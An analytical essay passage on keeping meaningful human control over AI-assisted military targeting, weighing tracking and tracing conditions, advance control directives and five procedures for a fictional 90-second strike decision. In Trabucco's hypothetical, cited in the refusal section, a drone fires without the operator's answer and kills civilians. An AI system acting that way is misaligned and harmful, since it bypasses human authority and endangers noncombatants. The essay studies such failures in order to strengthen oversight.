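In a post for the ICRC's blog, Ekelhof proposes asking how the military organisation ensures control over the decisions that matter. She thinks that asking whether the pilot has meaningful control may be the wrong question. Staff often develop and approve a target before anyone has considered which weapon to use, so a test of control applied when the weapon is released misses most of the human judgement in an attack. She warns that new rules based on a misunderstanding of how armies choose targets could weaken existing law.

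The two sides may be closer than this suggests. According to a commentary published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Moyes, who presented Article 36's argument in 2016, never meant physical control over a weapon. The commentary, whose author helped to develop the idea of meaningful human control, also counts the systems, processes and doctrines around an attack as forms of human control. The two sides still disagree about whether one person must have all the relevant knowledge before the attack.

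An organisation could pass an assessment although nobody in it knew enough to judge the target, if the assessment doesn't require anyone to. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, warns of an "accountability void" when commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers share responsibility for an autonomous weapon, because none of them may understand or control it well enough to be culpable. Hepworth and colleagues reply that people always decide to deploy a weapon, so a chain of responsibility always exists. But the people in that chain may sign off on something without understanding it, even when there are many of them, as there were between the database and the missile at Minab.

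Roorda argued that commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, even when no operator is involved in the attack itself. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) agree that a person can control a weapon from far away and long before an attack, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. Before deploying an autonomous weapon, a general would have to judge its accuracy, whether it could comply with the law in that place, how closely people should supervise it, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether an enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators had been trained. A procedure can require the general to know all this without providing a way to find out.

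### One person who understands

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. To show why this is difficult, they describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on new photographs, but only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A targeting system that recognised barracks by their perimeter walls could do equally well in tests and then identify a school as a barracks.

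The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers know exactly where a system fails but assume that commanders will allow for it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the system because nobody trained them properly. Each group meets only half of the condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that nobody is in control. The reported over-reliance on Maven before the Minab strike resembles this case.

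The condition also requires users to check before an attack, or have someone else check, that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and it requires designers to make that check possible. If a user could have checked and did not, their responsibility for the outcome traces back to that omission, much as a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash traces back to the decision to drink. On this view, a commander who accepts targeting software whose sources reviewers cannot see has already failed in this duty, regardless of the strike's outcome.

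Tracing is a useful test of a whole chain because an inspector can ask for a name. But one name may not be enough, because the person could be an engineer who understands the software and accepts responsibility for it but cannot stop a particular attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that the tracing condition does not guarantee that the system serves a good purpose.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes proximal from distal tracking and points out that a system can achieve the first perfectly while failing at the second. A missile that flies to the coordinates it was given follows its crew's immediate instruction, which is proximal tracking. It still fails at distal tracking, which concerns the commander's reason for the attack, if the commander wanted to destroy a naval building and the navy stopped using that building ten years ago.

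### Decisions recorded in advance

Devitt's (2023) chapter *Meaningful Human Command*, which shares its main title with the later work by Hepworth and colleagues, starts from three situations in which people cannot follow what machines are doing. There may be too many machines at once, as in a swarm. They may act faster than a person can think. Or they may do so little for so long, like a submarine drone crossing an ocean, that the person watching stops paying attention.

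One proposal adapts the advance care directive from medicine, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. A commander would sign an "advance control directive" for when a system is out of reach. Before signing, the commander would work through many scenarios with legal advisers, engineers and operational experts. They would slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones in simulation, so that people could examine each choice at a human pace.

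The directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can cope with, and the missions it may carry out. It would also state the commander's goals and attitude to risk, divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the commander, and specify what the system must record. The commander who signs the directive needs to know the system intimately. More senior commanders need to understand its main decision points, and Devitt suggests they should accept ultimate responsibility for its deployment. A signature based on partial or misleading information would not make the commander morally responsible, just as a patient who was misled has not properly consented.

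Circumstances change after the commander signs, a difficulty Devitt raises herself. She cites considerable evidence that medical directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because decisions near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition. A commander's position is worse in one respect, since the enemy is trying to create a situation the commander did not foresee, and the system will keep following the plan. Devitt replies that commanders could authorise a limited set of functions. This is more convincing for a torpedo sent to disable a ship, one of her examples, than for a drone searching a city.

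Article 36's 2016 paper also objects on legal grounds that trying to program these judgements into a machine abandons the case-by-case approach on which the law depends. The ICRC (2026) likewise says that the rules on attacks presuppose "context-specific human judgement" by the people who plan, decide upon or execute them. A commander's directive might meet that standard if it covers one imminent attack in a place the commander has studied, but probably not if it was signed months earlier for a whole theatre. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado relied on similarly broad classification criteria.

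Hepworth and colleagues use the term "meaningful human command" differently. They would give a machine the commander's intent, meaning the purpose, method and desired result of a mission, and let it act within those bounds as a junior officer would. This approach works better in unexpected situations than a list of permitted actions. However, it is harder to check afterwards because people may disagree about whether an attack fitted the intent, whereas an investigator can compare a list with a log.

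The chair of the UN expert group has suggested limits that could serve as a minimum for either version. According to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), the chair's summary of April 2026 calls on states to keep autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command and within a defined perimeter. Under these limits, the weapon must not be able to change its mission significantly, and people must be able to deactivate it in time. The last requirement is hard to reconcile with Devitt's directives, which are meant for machines that nobody can reach. A timer that ends the mission might partly satisfy the requirement.

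### Five procedures and a 90-second decision

Devitt wrote about autonomous systems, but officers who use advisory software can also settle things in advance. The July 2026 article in The Cove shows why they might want to. It describes a fictional Australian commander who receives a recommendation at 02:47 from an ally's AI model, with a confidence score of 0.94. The target is one of seven on a list that headquarters has been working on since the previous shift. The commander has never met anyone in the allied intelligence cell that has spent sixteen hours studying the pattern of life around the target. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise.

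The commander's training doesn't cover this situation. The commander asks the legal officer whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own, makes up a question to put to the allied cell, and authorises the strike, which goes well. The article says that the commander was lucky to have invented the right process, and offers five procedures that units could adapt.

The Cove calls them "exemplars only" and reports no trials or timings. The times below are rough estimates that assume everyone is already on the radio and speaks at about 150 words a minute.

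| Procedure | Failure it addresses | Time taken from the 90 seconds | Who needs what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-and-response: the operator reads out the recommendation, confidence score, model and data source, and the commander acknowledges each | The commander approves without noticing where the advice came from | 10 to 15 seconds | The operator needs all four items on the screen |
| Bias flag: staff mark a target if the data or model is suspect | Known doubts never reach the commander | Almost none if staff add it earlier | Whoever adds it must know where the data came from and when the model last changed |
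| Second authority above a set threshold | One person's mistake or haste | 20 to 40 seconds | The second officer needs evidence of their own |
| Legal officer's script of five questions | People forget a legal question under pressure | About 60 seconds in full | The legal officer needs answers from analysts and planners |
| After-action record | Errors recur, or people mistake luck for skill | None if software keeps the log | Reviewers need the model, the score, the flags and the evidence used |

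Reading out a confidence score helps only if the commander knows what it means. In Devitt's example, a sensor reports 95 per cent confidence that it sees an enemy truck. The figure describes how well the object fits the model, so an enemy may be able to produce the same figure with cardboard wheels and no truck. Even if a score of 0.94 is accurate, the chance that at least one of seven targets with that score is wrong is 1 − 0.94⁷, or about 35 per cent, assuming independent errors. Trabucco thinks that wording matters too, since an operator might respond differently to a 95 per cent chance of an enemy than to a one-in-twenty chance of hitting civilians. The operator could read out both, which would take two or three seconds.

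As the article describes it, the bias flag changes the paperwork and triggers a later review, but does not stop a strike. "Partner-provided" is one of the suggested reasons for a flag, so if all seven targets came from the ally's model, all seven would be flagged, and the flags would not help the commander tell them apart. A flag would be more useful if it included the specific concern, for instance that the model had changed on Tuesday and nobody had tested the new version.

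A unit could require a second officer's approval when expected civilian harm passes a threshold or when the recommendation comes from an ally. The unit would set that officer's rank and the longest delay allowed. This procedure is the most likely to catch a bad decision, but only if the second officer is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the first. An officer who hears the same four items over the radio and has 30 seconds to respond can add little.

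The legal script has five example questions. The first two are whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI" and whether the attack is proportionate given the collateral damage estimate. The next two are where the data came from and whether Australia's own rules of engagement allow the strike. The last is what the legal officer would ask with ten more seconds. The questions total 76 words, so reading them aloud would take the legal officer's entire 30 seconds, and five six-second answers would take another 30.

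The call-and-response takes 12 seconds, the script 60 and the second authority 30, so a commander who used every procedure in full would need 102 seconds. The procedures therefore do not fit the case for which the article proposes them unless the unit does some of the work earlier. Most of it can be done earlier, because the ally's standard, Australia's rules of engagement, the source of the data and the version of the model do not change between 02:47 and 02:48. Staff could settle these when the target goes on the list and leave two questions for the final window: whether this is still the same target, and who is near it now.

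The script leaves out whether forces should carry out a lawful strike, a question that also belongs in the earlier stage. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that, in British targeting doctrine, the legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike may still split a coalition or turn a neighbouring population against it. Nobody can assess these risks in half a minute, so somebody has to consider them beforehand.

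The after-action record comes too late to prevent harm in the strike it describes, but unlike an ordinary accident inquiry, it also covers AI-derived strikes that went well. The records go to a higher formation, which can compare them. A single commander who relied on an improvised check without mishap would learn only that the strike had worked. Reviewers with fifty records might notice that commanders had no independent evidence in thirty of the cases.

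### Refusal and time to think

The Cove's article ends by telling its readers, "You can say no," but it proposes no protection for those who do. They may need it because, as Devitt explains, people who supervise very fast systems can feel powerless and may avoid intervening, even when things seem to be going badly, so that nobody can blame them. An army could promise not to punish an operator who honestly refuses or delays and gives a reason, such as a building that does not match its description. It could also review both refusals and approvals to see whether either had become a habit. Speaking up takes seconds, but the target may escape. Operators also need information on which to base a refusal, and a promise of protection does not give that to a pilot who has no picture of the target.

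The system must treat an operator's silence as a refusal. Trabucco imagines a drone that asks permission to strike a vehicle that will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. With three seconds left, the operator is still deciding. Having received no answer, the drone fires with one second to go and kills six noncombatants. If the default were to hold fire, the army could lose a target when an operator hesitated, but that is usually the better mistake when civilians are close by. It might not be when the target is an incoming missile, so commanders would have to choose the default for each kind of engagement.

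A minimum review time protects people who would otherwise feel obliged to keep up. Hepworth and colleagues, summarising earlier work on meaningful human control, say that a system must give the operator enough time to understand the information and decide, and that commanders must weigh that time against military necessity. The experiments described earlier do not show how much time is enough.

In the Australian example, a two-minute minimum that began when the recommendation arrived would rule out the strike. If the minimum also counted the hours when the target was on the list, it would not delay the strike, provided that an Australian had used some of that time to examine the evidence. Waiting helps little if the reviewer has nothing new to examine, and a timer alone can't show whether anyone examined the evidence, so the rule should specify what the reviewer has to look at.

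### Whether more approvals spread responsibility too thinly

All these procedures add people or steps, which could make matters worse. If an operator, a commander, a second officer and a legal officer all approve a target, each may assume that the others would have noticed a problem. Each may also feel less responsible, as the intermediaries did in the earlier experiments. Adding a fifth approval might then make people more confident in the target even if the fifth person had no new information about it.

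Reports that agree can mislead even people who take full responsibility. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. Responsibility was clear and everybody had looked, but the reports agreed and were wrong. He thinks an AI system that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting one make the decision.

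In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon designate one individual in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. They also want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage, and systems to keep readable logs of their reasoning. Individual accountability and operator review work well together if the reviewers report to the accountable person and each check something different. An analyst can answer for the age of the image, a legal officer for the legal advice, and the commander for the decision to proceed.

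Naming one person is only a partial answer, because an army might pick the most junior officer who could plausibly have said no, and that officer would become the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. The person named should be able to delay the attack and demand the evidence behind it. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition, this person must also know how the system fails. In the Australian example, the commander has the authority but barely knows the model, so the unit would have to teach the commander how it fails before giving them the job.

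### If the target had been the wrong house

The fictional strike succeeds, so the story does not test whether the procedures would catch a mistake. If the allied cell had spent its sixteen hours watching the wrong house, the operator would still correctly read out 0.94, and the commander would acknowledge it. The flag would show that the target came from an ally. A second officer with the same file would probably agree with the commander. The after-action record would only help protect families in later strikes.

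The legal officer first asks what evidence the Australians have apart from the AI's recommendation. This is the question that could stop the attack, because in this case they have none. The Cove does not specify what should happen then. If the unit holds fire for lack of other evidence, it spares the house, but the same rule would also spare a real target on another night when the ally was right. If the unit only records the answer, the strike goes ahead with better records. The unit could often avoid this choice by asking the question as soon as the house went on the list, while an analyst still had hours to check the address.
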